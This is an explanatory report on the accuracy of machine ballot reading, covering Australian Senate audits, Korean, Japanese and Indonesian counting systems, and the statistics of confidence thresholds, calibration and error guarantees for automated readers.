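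The auditors needed the paper ballots to catch some of the image errors. In the Northern Territory in 2022, one ballot had a light smudge over a number that was still legible on paper. The scanner darkened the smudge and made the number unreadable in the image, so the preference was not counted. Operators who work only from images also cannot notice when a ballot has no image, as happened with two ballots in New South Wales. Two others in the same batch had duplicate images.

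Most of the remaining errors came from unclear handwriting or from voters who had not followed the instructions, and these problems affect both readers at once. In 2025 the audit found 37 data errors in 11,408 ballots, or about 1 in 308, which is roughly a hundred times the rate in the example with independent mistakes. People also introduced errors. On one South Australian ballot in 2022, the person doing the second data entry swapped a 2 and a 3, and the wrong order ended up in the final record.

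Software would probably make more errors without human checks. Blom and colleagues, in their study of random errors, cited a best published error rate of 0.18% per digit on MNIST, a standard collection of neatly prepared handwritten digits. At that rate, a program would misread at least one digit on about 1.1% of ballots with six digits. The program that produced their confusion table misread 0.89% of digits, which would affect 5.2% of such ballots. Neither figure comes from the commission's own software, but both are well above the 0.44% that the audit found after human checks.

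### Who decides what counts as an error

The audited rates depend on who settled the doubtful cases. In 2022, when testers thought the data were wrong, Axiom sent the ballot to three experienced officers from the electoral commission. Each read it separately, without seeing the recorded version. Axiom counted an exception only if all three disagreed with the recorded reading, so a ballot counted as correct even if two of them did.

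This rule avoids calling a reasonable judgement an error, but it also lowers the reported error rate by an unknown amount. If each officer independently notices 90% of wrong readings, all three will notice the same error only 73% of the time, so the audit will miss about a quarter of these errors.

The procedure had changed by 2025. According to EY's *Senate Ballot Paper Assurance* (2025), the accounting firm reviewed each possible exception twice and then passed it to the commission for comment. EY considered the commission's advice on its rules for reading ballots but made the final classification itself. This is more independent than a veto by any one of three officers. Still, the organisation under audit advised on every case that might count against it, and the report does not give how many possible exceptions EY dropped.

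### Criticism of the sampling

In their 2022 paper on auditing the Senate count, Blom and colleagues recommended that officials finalize the digital record of each batch and give it to scrutineers before anybody knows which ballots the auditors will draw. Officials would then roll dice in public and use the result to start a published program that picks the ballots. If the choice were predictable, an attacker could avoid detection by altering only ballots that nobody was going to check.

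The first audit met part of this standard. Testers waited until the commission's system had confirmed the data, and scrutineers were entitled to watch. But Axiom Associates normally took five ballots from the first batch in each selected container, which holds up to ten batches. Anyone who knew this could have guessed that the later batches would not be inspected. In 2025 EY drew three batches at random from each container and five ballots from each batch, so any batch could be inspected.

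Sampling ballots in batches saves work but makes the result less certain, because ballots in one batch pass through the same scanner and may share errors. In Victoria in 2022, three of the sampled ballots with no image came from a single batch. The 2025 intervals for each state match a standard formula that assumes ballots were drawn independently, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

The two audits also could not detect an extra record with no paper ballot behind it, because the testers started from a ballot and looked for its record. The 2022 report acknowledges this and leaves the problem to separate checks on computer security.

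### Whether the errors could have changed a seat

Blom and colleagues proposed comparing the range of likely errors in each state with the smallest number of changes they could find that would elect somebody else. If the whole range lies below that number, the audit can stop. If the number falls inside the range, auditors should check more ballots.

In Victoria in 2022, changing 9,341 votes could have replaced the winner. The draft audit report estimates that about 25,400 Victorian ballots had exceptions, with a 95% range from 8,833 to 41,947. That range includes 9,341, so under the researchers' test the sample was too small to show whether errors changed the result. This is weak evidence against the result, because more than a third of the estimated exceptions would have had to be exactly the changes needed to replace the winner.

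The commission has since asked for a different calculation. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Senate Election 2025* (2025) takes the last candidate elected in a state and the one who just missed out, and asks how far random errors could move the gap between them. If the two hold N votes and a share r of them are wrong, each correction changes the gap by 2 in a random direction, so the standard deviation of the total change is

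2√(Nr)

In New South Wales, N was 1,252,638 and the highest plausible error rate was 1.1%. That gives about 13,800 misread votes and a standard deviation of 235. The actual gap was 17,326 votes, or about 73 standard deviations after a small adjustment. The bureau found similarly tiny chances of a different result in Victoria and Western Australia.

This analysis assumes that errors favour neither candidate. If all 13,800 errors had hurt the losing candidate, they would have moved the gap by about 27,600 votes, more than enough to change who won the seat. At the best estimate of the error rate, 0.62%, completely one-sided errors would have moved the gap by about 15,500 votes, too few to change the result.

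The auditors reported no sign of systematic bias, but 44 exceptions are too few to rule out a moderate bias. Even without bias, a split of 26 to 18 or more uneven would occur about three times in ten. EY's report also breaks the exceptions down by state and type, but not by party. As the simulations of the Tasmanian contest showed, misreadings that are random for each digit can still take more votes from one candidate than from another.

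The bureau's calculation also assumes that a correction moves a vote between candidates who are still in the running, which fits the evidence badly. The most common data error in 2025 was a list of preferences cut short, which can remove a ballot from the count before the last seat is decided. Correcting that error would return a vote to the count, which changes the gap half as much as moving a vote from one of the final two candidates to the other. However, the ballots at risk then include some that neither of those candidates held. The gaps in 2025 were large enough to allow for such inaccuracies, but the formula would be less reassuring in a race as close as Tasmania's in 2016.

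Better estimates of the margin, the number of votes that must change to alter a result, would reduce the need for such assumptions. *Advances in STV Margin Computation* (2026) improves the guaranteed minimum margin for smaller contests under the Senate's type of voting. It calculates that, with an error rate of 1%, an audit of the Northern Territory's 2022 election would need about 106 ballots on average, compared with almost 100,000 under the older estimate. The method does not yet work for the large states, which have 6 to 12 seats to fill and sometimes hundreds of candidates.

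*Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) reports a more optimistic result for large contests, finding that a few hundred ballots are often enough to audit Australian state elections. However, the Meek method transfers votes differently from the method used in the Senate, so the figure may not apply to the official count.

### South Korea's sorting machines

South Korean voters press a stamp next to the name of their choice. Since 2002 the country has used machines that sort the ballots into a pile for each candidate, according to the National Election Commission's *Counting*. If a machine cannot classify a ballot, perhaps because the stamp is smudged or touches a line, it puts the ballot in a separate pile for people to read. Officials also inspect the sorted piles afterward.

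Asia Business Daily's *Ballot Counting Devices Are Divided Into Counters and Sorters* describes how, for years, election officials and observers watched in pairs as a second machine counted about 300 ballots a minute. The commission slowed the machines to 150 a minute starting with the 2017 presidential election, but each ballot was still in view for less than half a second. That may be long enough to notice a stray ballot in a pile of identical ones, but it is too short to study a doubtful stamp.

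The dispute about these machines concerned the ballots they set aside as unclassified. Park Geun-hye beat Moon Jae-in in the 2012 presidential election, and critics later pointed out that she did better among these ballots than among the sorted ones. *A Measure to Detect Between-Candidate Relative Inequality Generated by Optical Scan Counters* (Chun, Bergeron and colleagues, 2017), presented at an American political science conference, analyzed the data. Two of its authors worked for Project Boo, the company behind a documentary that made the same case to the public.

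The argument compares two ratios. The first is Park's votes divided by Moon's among the unclassified ballots, and the second is the same ratio among the sorted ballots. If the machines were equally likely to set aside either candidate's ballots, the first ratio divided by the second should be close to 1. A much higher figure that recurs across the country is very unlikely to be chance, so it needs an explanation.

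One explanation is that older voters, who favoured Park, may also have been more likely to stamp their ballots in ways that the machines could not classify. For example, in a made-up election with 100,000 voters, half are older and prefer candidate A by 65% to 35%, while the younger half prefer B by the same margin. The machines set aside 5% of the older voters' ballots and 1% of the younger voters'.

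| | Votes for A | Votes for B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set aside, older voters | 1,625 | 875 | 1.86 |
| Set aside, younger voters | 175 | 325 | 0.54 |
| All set aside | 1,800 | 1,200 | 1.50 |
| Sorted by machine | 48,200 | 48,800 | 0.99 |

The ratio of ratios is about 1.5, although the machines treated A's and B's ballots identically within each age group and made no mistakes. So a high ratio by itself is not evidence of fraud. But the example requires older voters' ballots to fail five times as often as younger voters' ballots, which is a large difference. If the age groups were further apart politically, at 75% to 25%, older voters' ballots would have to fail only a little over twice as often for A to lead by 1.5 to 1 among the ballots set aside. Ballots are secret, so nobody can measure the failure rate for each age group directly.

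The ratio is also weak evidence about whether anybody lost votes. People read the unclassified ballots and add them to the totals, so an uneven split among those ballots does no harm if people read them correctly. The more serious possibility is that a machine put Moon's ballots in Park's pile, which people can check by looking through that pile.

Lawsuits have not settled how accurate the machines are. In the Supreme Court of Korea's *2016수64 국회의원선거무효* (2016), a plaintiff asked the court to annul a parliamentary election result in Daejeon. He argued that a ballot sorter with its printer and control computer was a computer system that the election law did not allow in an ordinary election. The court dismissed the suit without ruling on its merits.

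The election commission strengthened the human check in 2024. The National Election Commission's *주요 부정선거 의혹에 대한 설명자료* (2025), a leaflet answering fraud allegations, explains that staff now go through the ballots by hand before running them through the counting machine. This gives them time to notice any ballot that a sorter put in the wrong pile. The commission also keeps the sorters' original ballot images until the winner's term ends and has restricted which USB devices the sorters accept.

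### Japan's handwritten names

Japanese voters write the name of a candidate or party, and many local election offices use machines to read the names and sort the ballots. The machines set aside ballots they cannot read for staff to decide. Staff also look through the sorted bundles before adding up the votes. South Korea's machines do a similar job, but they read an official stamp, which varies far less than handwriting.

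Reading a ballot correctly may not be enough to identify the voter's choice. If two candidates share a surname and the voter wrote only that name, Japanese law splits the vote between them in proportion to their other votes, so a machine that assigned the ballot to one of them would miscount it.

### Indonesia's tally sheets

In Indonesia's election of February 2024, polling-station workers counted the ballots by hand and wrote the totals on large paper forms. They photographed the forms with Sirekap, an application from the General Elections Commission. Software read the digits, and the commission published the resulting totals online while the official tally was still under way. Because Sirekap read tally sheets, not ballots, its errors cannot be compared with the rates for Australia.

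A misread digit on a tally sheet can do much more damage than one on a ballot. If the software reads 117 as 717, it gives a candidate 600 votes that nobody cast. Arithmetic checks can catch many of these mistakes, since the candidates' totals must add up to the number of valid votes and cannot exceed the number of voters. Yet the website showed some polling stations with more votes than voters. People noticed because the photographs of the forms appeared next to the figures, and many took the errors for fraud.

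The commission acknowledged the misreadings and corrected wrong figures as it found them. In March it stopped showing the running totals but left the photographs online. The official result came from a separate tally, in which officials added up the paper forms at public meetings, first in each subdistrict and then at higher levels. Losing candidates raised Sirekap when they challenged the result, and the Constitutional Court rejected their challenges in April.

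### Which designs left the machine's reading unchecked

Only Indonesia published large numbers of machine readings without a reliable check, and those readings did not determine who won. For the official results, people in each country looked at the paper or an image of it, regardless of the machine's confidence.

| Election | Check on readings that gave the machine no trouble |
|---|---|
| Australia, Senate | A person types in every ballot without seeing the machine's reading |
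| South Korea, before 2024 | People watch the sorted ballots pass through a counter |
| South Korea, since 2024 | People go through the sorted ballots by hand |
| Japan | People look through the sorted bundles |
| Indonesia, published totals | No reliable check before publication |
| Indonesia, official result | Officials add up the paper forms |

Australia's check is the most independent because the typist cannot simply agree with the machine. The typist works from scanned images, though, so any fault in the scan affects the check too. Korean officials look through the paper ballots themselves, but they already know what the machine decided and may see what they expect.

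In American counts, by contrast, a reading that the scanner doesn't flag normally gets no second look. Checking every reading would remove that weakness but take a lot of work. In 2025, Australian operators had to type in the preferences from about 16 million Senate ballots, so the software gave them a second reading to compare with their own but didn't reduce the typing.

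## How is a confidence threshold set, and what can it guarantee?

A cheaper alternative to checking every reading is to check only the ones most likely to be wrong. The machine gives each reading a confidence score, counts the readings that score above an acceptance threshold, and sends the rest to officials. Two rates describe how well this works:

- the residual error rate is the number of misreadings among accepted readings, divided by the number of accepted readings
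- the rejection rate is the number of readings sent to officials, divided by the number of all readings

Raising the threshold increases the rejection rate. It also lowers the residual error rate, as long as wrong readings tend to score lower than right ones. A threshold that rejects everything leaves no residual errors and amounts to a hand count.

### The price of fewer errors

The Humboldt test gives four points on this trade-off. Barretto and colleagues tried their network, their imitation of a two-threshold scanner, and two combinations of these programs. The cautious combination sent a contest to officials if either program flagged it or if the two disagreed on the vote. The lenient one sent only contests that both programs flagged.

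| Program | Targets sent to officials | Accepted targets misread | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient combination | 430 (0.6%) | 55 | 1 in 1,240 |
| Network alone | 1,465 (2.1%) | 24 | 1 in 2,800 |
| Two thresholds alone | 2,181 (3.2%) | 72 | 1 in 920 |
| Cautious combination | 3,242 (4.7%) | 15 | 1 in 4,360 |

Compared with the lenient combination, the network alone sends 1,035 more targets to officials and makes 31 fewer errors, or about 33 extra reviews for each error avoided. Switching from the network alone to the cautious combination requires about 200 extra reviews for each error avoided. Neither combination can catch the last 15 errors, because the two programs agreed on the same wrong reading. Barretto and colleagues thought that raising the network's own threshold might work as well as the cautious combination, but they didn't publish results for other thresholds.

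### Chow's rule

How many reviews is it worth spending to avoid one error? Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for deciding when a machine should refuse to answer. Let c be the cost of having officials review a reading, m the cost of a misreading, and p the chance that the reading is right. Accepting the reading has an expected cost of (1 − p)m, and reviewing it costs c. Review is therefore cheaper when

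1 − p > c / m

If avoiding one misreading is worth up to 10,000 reviews, the machine should accept a reading only when its chance of error is below 1 in 10,000, which means a confidence above 0.9999. At one minute per review, 10,000 reviews take an official about 167 hours.

The formula assumes that officials always read marks correctly. If they err with probability e, a review costs c + em, and the limit on the right-hand side rises to c/m + e. If officials misread 1 doubtful mark in 1,000, the machine should keep any reading whose chance of error is below 1.1 in 1,000, so a threshold of 0.9999 would be too strict.

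It is hard to decide how much weight to give a misreading relative to a review. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) point out in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that the two losses may be in different units, as they are here, where a review takes minutes and a misreading takes away a vote. They analysed two alternatives that don't require this weighting. An office can fix the highest residual error rate it will tolerate and minimise reviews, or fix the number of reviews it can handle and minimise errors. They proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts readings up to some cutoff on their chance of error.

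The cutoffs can be very different, though. Suppose 99,000 of 100,000 targets are plain, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being misread, and the other 1,000 contain faint ticks, each with a 1 in 200 chance. Accepting everything would produce about five misreadings, a rate of 1 in 20,000, so an office with a residual limit of 1 in 10,000 would review nothing. Chow's rule with a cost ratio of 1 to 10,000 would send all 1,000 ticks to review. A limit on the average error rate can be met despite a high error rate on hard targets if there are enough easy ones. In this example, nearly all the errors would affect voters who made ticks.

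Chow's rule also needs p to be the true chance of being right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer the best when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A ballot reader could have one threshold for "vote" and another for "empty". The Humboldt network sometimes read an X as an empty oval, which is a reason to be stricter about "empty". But about 69% of the targets were empty, so even a slightly stricter threshold could create a lot of work for human reviewers.

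### From one target to a whole contest

Officials review one contest at a time, so the scores for its targets have to be combined. Barretto and colleagues multiplied them and sent the contest to officials if the product was below 0.95. Five targets with scores of 0.99 pass, with a product of 0.951, but six fail, with a product of 0.941. If n targets have equal scores, each score has to be at least 0.95^(1/n), which is 0.975 for two targets, 0.990 for five and 0.997 for twenty. Contests with many candidates therefore go to review more often, even if their marks are as clear as those in a short contest.

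Multiplying the probabilities that each reading is right is a reasonable way to estimate confidence in a whole contest, since a longer contest gives the machine more chances to make a mistake. The product is exact only if the errors are independent, and a crooked scan can spoil every oval in a contest at once. But the product is still a safe estimate, because it is almost the lowest possible value. If five readings each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are right is between 95% and 99%, however the errors are related, and the product is 95.1%.

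A product of 0.95 is a lenient threshold by Chow's standard. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a contest that barely passes has a 5% chance of containing a misreading. Accepting that risk would make sense if a misreading cost only 20 times as much as a review. At a cost ratio of 1 to 10,000, the product would have to exceed 0.9999, and each of five equal scores would have to exceed 0.99998. The network's actual error rate was far below 5% because most contests passed easily.

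The rule may also send some clear votes to officials for review. The network chooses among seven types of target, and the score appears to be the probability of the chosen type. If the network gives a mark a 60% chance of being an X and a 39% chance of being a check mark, the score would be 0.60, even though together these give the mark a 99% chance of being a vote. Adding the probabilities of all the types that count as votes would avoid such reviews.

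Barretto and colleagues got the best results by also reviewing any contest in which the network found three or more types of mark. This second rule doesn't depend on confidence, so it can catch a contest where every mark is easy to classify but the combination is odd, perhaps because the voter made a correction.

### Testing a threshold on fresh ballots

An office can get a guarantee about the residual error rate without trusting the scores as probabilities. The method is to choose the threshold on one set of labelled ballots, freeze both the model and the threshold, and run them on a second set that played no part in the choice. Testers then count the accepted targets, n, and the misreadings among them, k. The upper limit on the true error rate is the value b that solves

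Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j targets from n. The left-hand side is the probability that a machine with error rate b would make k errors or fewer. If δ is 5%, any machine with an error rate above b would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so well. With k = 0, the equation gives the familiar limit of about 3/n.

In the Humboldt test, the network misread 24 of 67,147 accepted targets, or about 1 in 2,800. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1 in 2,000. That limit is valid only if the team chose the 0.95 threshold using other ballots. They probably did, since they had set aside part of their training data for such choices.

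The equation also gives the number of accepted targets that a test needs.

| Limit to demonstrate with 95% confidence | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 500,000 | 1.5 million | 2.4 million | 3.1 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million | 63 million |

At 86 targets per ballot, 30 million targets would take about 350,000 ballots, nearly four times as many as Pueblo County received in the election that Barretto and colleagues studied. Targets that the machine sends to officials don't count towards the total. Before it starts a test, a lab also has to decide how many errors it will allow. If it plans for none, sees one and then extends the test to 2.4 million targets, the chance of passing a bad machine is higher than 5%.

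The weakest part of the argument is the binomial equation's assumption that every target is an independent trial. The 1.5 million targets needed for a limit of 1 in 500,000 come from only about 17,400 ballots. If none of those ballots contains a misreading, the share of all ballots with one is probably below 1 in 5,800. That corresponds to 1 target in 500,000 if each affected ballot has a single misread target. But if a voter's unusual marking style typically causes ten misreadings on one ballot, the same result supports a limit of only 1 in 50,000. Testers can allow for this by treating the ballot as the unit of the test.

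### Choosing among many thresholds

Trying many thresholds on the same set of labelled ballots and keeping the most convenient one that passes raises the chance of choosing a bad threshold that passed by luck. Labelled ballots are expensive, which encourages this reuse. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of passing a bad threshold, at least one would do so 64% of the time. Neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same targets, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

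Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, solved this with an algorithm that limits how many thresholds it tries. It sorts the labelled examples by confidence and starts with a threshold in the middle. If the binomial limit there is below the target error rate, it tries a lower threshold; if not, it tries a higher one, halving the range each time. With N labelled examples, it needs about log₂ N steps, and it divides δ by that number to keep the chance of any false pass below δ. The guarantee holds for any confidence score as long as the labelled and future examples are independent draws from the same source, though a poor score will mean more rejections.

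The method was tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was right 93.5% of the time. The threshold was set using about 5,000 labelled images, allowing a 0.1% chance that the guarantee would fail.

| Target error rate | Share of test images accepted | Error rate among accepted test images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |

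These target error rates are very loose for an election, since 1% is 5,000 times the federal limit of 1 in 500,000. The sample was too small to support a strict target. With 13 steps and a 0.1% chance that the guarantee fails, even 5,000 accepted images without an error would have guaranteed only an error rate below about 0.19%. To guarantee a limit of 1 in 500,000 with 95% confidence, the algorithm would need about 3 million accepted voting targets without an error. A single test of a threshold chosen on other data would need about half as many.

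*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to avoid most of this penalty. For each threshold, the tester starts with the hypothesis that its error rate is too high, then uses the binomial equation to calculate the probability of seeing so few errors if that were true. The tester fixes the order in advance, usually from the strictest threshold to the most lenient, and tests each one at the full 5% level. Testing stops at the first threshold that fails, and any that passed before it is safe to use. No correction is needed because a bad threshold can be approved only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

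With a very low error limit, the starting threshold needs to be chosen carefully, because the strictest thresholds accept the fewest targets and may fail only because there are too few readings to show that the error rate is within the limit. In an experiment on photographs with an error limit of 15%, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. The equivalent minimum for a limit of 1 in 500,000 is about 1.5 million targets. Their method, like the earlier one, assumes independent draws from an unchanging source.

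Later work has mostly refined these guarantees without removing the need for data. *Certified by Abstention* (2026), a study of programs that check language models' reasoning, calculates the smallest sample that can support a certificate. With an error limit of 10%, 90% confidence and 20 candidate thresholds, it takes 51 accepted examples without an error, about 2.3 times as many as for a single threshold. For an error limit of 1 in 500,000 with 95% confidence, testing 20 thresholds instead of one would double the requirement to about 3 million. The study also criticises the common practice of counting a failure to issue any certificate as an error rate of zero, which can make a method look safe when it has accepted nothing.

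*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) presents a procedure that guarantees both a minimum acceptance rate and a maximum error rate. It splits the labelled data into one part for training, one for choosing candidate thresholds and one, used only once, for the certificate. If no threshold meets both limits, the procedure reports that the task is infeasible. In an election office, the minimum acceptance rate limits officials' workload. Without it, a threshold could meet the error limit by sending nearly everything to officials, as the best darkness thresholds at Humboldt did when they had to match the network's accuracy. Yu and Liu assume independent draws and make no claim about changed conditions.

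Another approach, conformal prediction, gives guarantees that hold on average. It requires the labelled and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) applies it in two stages, first selecting which cases to accept and then controlling the risk among them. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, distinguish two quantities that an office might want to limit: the expected share of misreadings among accepted readings, and the expected number of accepted misreadings as a share of all readings, including those that went to officials.

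The second kind is easier to compare with a winner's lead. In a contest with 2 million targets, a limit of 1 in 100,000 means no more than 20 accepted misreadings on average. That average is taken over all the labelled samples an office might draw, so an office with an unlucky sample could be well above the limit and not know it. The binomial methods keep the chance of exceeding the limit below 5%. A guarantee that holds only on average needs less labelled data. Conformal risk control, a related method, in effect adds one imaginary error to the labelled sample, so about 500,000 targets without an error are enough for a limit of 1 in 500,000.

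### Calibration

Chow's rule needs more than a good ranking. It needs calibrated scores, so that of all the readings with a score of 0.99, about 99% are correct. To check this, researchers sort labelled readings into groups by score and compare the average score in each group with the share that were right. A common summary is the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

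where n_b is the number of readings in group b. If a group has an average score of 0.99 but only 97% of its readings are right, its gap is 0.02, and the ECE is the average of such gaps, weighted by group size.

This average can look excellent even when a ballot reader is badly calibrated on difficult marks. If 97% of targets are perfectly calibrated and the other 3% have scores that are too high by 0.1, the ECE is only 0.003. Researchers often use 15 groups of equal size. Marginal marks made up less than 3% of the Humboldt targets, so they could all fall into one group, mixed with ordinary ovals.

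The usual way to correct a network's confidence scores is temperature scaling. A network turns its raw scores into probabilities with an exponential formula. Temperature scaling first divides the raw scores by a number T, which developers fit on labelled data. If a network is choosing between "vote" and "empty" and the raw scores differ by 9.21, its confidence is 0.9999. With T = 1.1, the confidence falls to 0.99977, and the implied chance of error more than doubles, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 4,300. With T = 2, the confidence falls to 0.99. A small error in T can therefore matter a lot when the threshold is near 0.9999.

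With two classes, temperature scaling never changes how readings rank by confidence. Testing accepted ballots would therefore lead to the same readings being approved before and after scaling, provided the threshold was adjusted to match. Only rules that treat the score as a probability, such as Chow's rule, benefit from the scaling.

Checking whether a score of 0.9999 is accurate takes a great many readings with that score. Among 1,000 of them, a calibrated reader would make 0.1 errors on average, and one with three times the claimed error rate would make 0.3. Testers would usually see no errors from either. Distinguishing an error rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000, with a 5% risk of being wrong in each direction, takes about 170,000 readings near that score.

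Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, a preprint, argues that this difficulty is unavoidable. If m is the number of labelled examples and ε the model's error rate, no method can detect miscalibration about as large as ε when m × ε is below roughly 1. Measuring the size of the miscalibration is harder still. Ignoring constant factors, the smallest reliable estimate is

(Lε / m)^(1/3)

where L describes how sharply calibration can change from one score to the next. With L = 1, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and 67,000 labelled targets, roughly the size of the Humboldt test, this is about 0.001, ten times the error rate itself. Reducing it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 100 million labelled targets. Wang also shows that testers need far fewer labels if they can choose which confidence levels to sample, for example by labelling extra readings near the threshold.

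An office still needs labeled ballots to estimate its misreadings. If the scores were calibrated, it could add up 1 − p over all the accepted readings, but Wang proves that this cannot replace a test. A model could give identical readings and scores on two sets of ballots, yet be right on one set and often wrong on the other. Any method that uses only the model's output would give the same estimate for both. Asking a second model to judge the first one's readings doesn't help if nobody knows how often the second is right.

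The labels themselves can be a problem when people disagree about them. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes that standard methods assume each example has one correct label, and instead calibrates scores to the spread of people's answers. If seven out of ten officials would call a mark a vote, calibrating to the majority's answer pushes the score towards 1, while calibrating to all ten answers keeps it near 0.7. The second score is more useful for deciding what to review, because a machine should not settle a mark alone when officials disagree about it.

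### Confidence in newer models

Image classifiers have a reputation for overconfidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites work showing that some simple classifiers, including logistic regression, are also overconfident, even with few parameters and plenty of data. Barretto and colleagues did not report whether their network's scores were calibrated.

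Some newer networks are more accurate than older ones but tend to be underconfident, according to *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), which compared three recent designs with three older ones on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. ConvNeXt, a recent design, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. Underconfidence is the safer fault in a ballot reader, because it causes unnecessary reviews instead of hidden errors. But even an ECE of 0.016 is 160 times as large as the 1 in 10,000 chance of error that a threshold of 0.9999 allows.

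Results from photographs may not apply to ballots. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks, the family to which the Humboldt model belongs, were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of the models' age. Recalibration could also make scores worse when the images differed greatly from the ones used to fit the recalibration.

Vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture in words, offer two kinds of confidence. One is the probability the model assigned to each piece of text, or token, in its answer. The other is stated confidence, a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that stated confidence was too high across most of its range, though models trained to reason about images did better.

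*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared token probabilities with stated confidence in two small models reading degraded images. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of up to 0.99, while stated confidence did no better than chance. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Earlier research on language models had found stated confidence better calibrated in some cases, so the result may not hold for larger models. Even an AUROC of 0.99 means that a wrong answer scores higher, on average, than 1% of the right ones. In a count of 10 million targets, officials would have to review about 100,000 correct readings to reach a typical misreading.

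Extra training may improve the calibration of a model's confidence scores without making them more informative about a particular ballot. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied the visual description and reasoning that came before a model's stated confidence. In roughly 64% to 73% of cases, the model's confidence in what it had seen barely changed. After training designed to improve calibration, that share rose to 70% to 79%. Such a model's scores could match its average accuracy even if it gave a smudged name the same score as a clear one.

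For handwritten names and numbers, the confidence score also depends on how the program combines token probabilities. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of when such models should decline to read text in images, includes a measure that takes the geometric mean of these probabilities. Suppose a name has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.999 and one with 0.5. The geometric mean is 0.93, but the product, which estimates the chance that the whole name is right, is only 0.50. A long name with one illegible letter could therefore pass a threshold of 0.9 if the program uses the geometric mean.

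Some makers of closed models don't provide token probabilities, so an election office might not have them. Stated confidence would then be the main alternative, and it often comes on a coarse scale. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* used whole numbers from 0 to 10, which can't distinguish a reading with a 1 in 100 chance of error from one with a 1 in 10,000 chance.

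## When does a confident machine misread a ballot?

A confidence threshold catches a misreading only if the machine gives it a low score. In the Humboldt test, Barretto and colleagues accepted a contest only if the product of its scores was at least 0.95, so every target in an accepted contest scored at least 0.95. The network still misread 24 of these targets. A higher threshold might have caught some of them, but nobody has published the individual scores that would show how many.

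### Unfamiliar marks and off-centre ovals

The network sometimes labelled an X as an empty oval, which loses the vote without alerting anyone. But most of its mistakes involved badly centred ovals, and it seemed more sensitive to poor centring than the darkness thresholds were.

The network's design may explain this. Its filters slide across the whole image and respond to a pen stroke anywhere, but the next layer has separate weights for each position. If nearly all the training ovals were centred, the weights near the edges were trained on few strokes. A darkness count is not affected by position as long as the ink falls inside the measured area. Many image classifiers have a pooling layer, which merges neighbouring positions so that small shifts matter less. Barretto and colleagues tried one and decided that images of 28 by 28 pixels were too small to need it.

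The formula for the network's confidence can also produce a high value for a strange image. The probabilities of the seven classes must add up to one, so a class that fits the image badly can still get a high probability if the others fit much worse. If the raw score for "empty" is 5 points above each of the other six, the network is 96% confident that the oval is empty. One of the seven classes appears to have been a catch-all for odd marks, but the labelled sample had only 72 examples of it.

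More examples would help, but rare marks are hard to find. The Humboldt sample had 93 check marks, about one in every 1,600 targets. After the team set aside targets for testing and tuning, the network probably trained on only about 40 of the check marks. Finding 1,000 at the same frequency would mean searching about 1.6 million targets. A program could shorten the search by skipping ovals with no ink, but it might also skip the faintest marks, which are among the most useful for training.

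There will also be marking styles that nobody has collected, like the unusual marks on a single ballot that Zhao and colleagues' basic model missed. That model scores only the marks it finds, so an acceptance threshold can't catch the ones it misses.

Comparing the sheet with a blank ballot solved this problem, both in the two later versions of the model and in the subtraction program, which needs no training. But the comparison also picks up ink that isn't a vote, such as a gold-coloured printing stain over one candidate's oval. In tests with wrinkled ballots, the subtraction program found many votes that weren't there because it couldn't line up the creased paper with the blank. The basic learned model read the same ballots correctly.

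Off-centre ovals are easier to fix. Barretto and colleagues used Pueblo's timing marks to get four reference points for each oval, which made the crops much more accurate. A program can also measure how well it has located an oval, as VotingWorks' match score does, and send badly located ones to officials. Neither method helps with a thin X in the centre of a perfect crop.

### A new county, printer or scanner

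A model's error rate can rise in a new county because voters there mark their ballots differently, even if the model reads each kind of mark as well as before. Suppose a machine confidently misreads 4% of thin crosses and reads everything else correctly. If 1 target in 1,000 contains a thin cross, its error rate is 1 in 25,000. If the next county's voters use ballpoint pens and draw a thin cross in 1 target in 50, the rate is 1 in 1,250. With the same model and threshold, a guarantee based on the first county's ballots would understate the second county's error rate by a factor of 20.

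New equipment can also change the images. Humboldt used a Hart InterCivic scanner and Pueblo used a Dominion scanner. Barretto and colleagues retrained their network for Pueblo but did not report how well the Humboldt version would have worked there.

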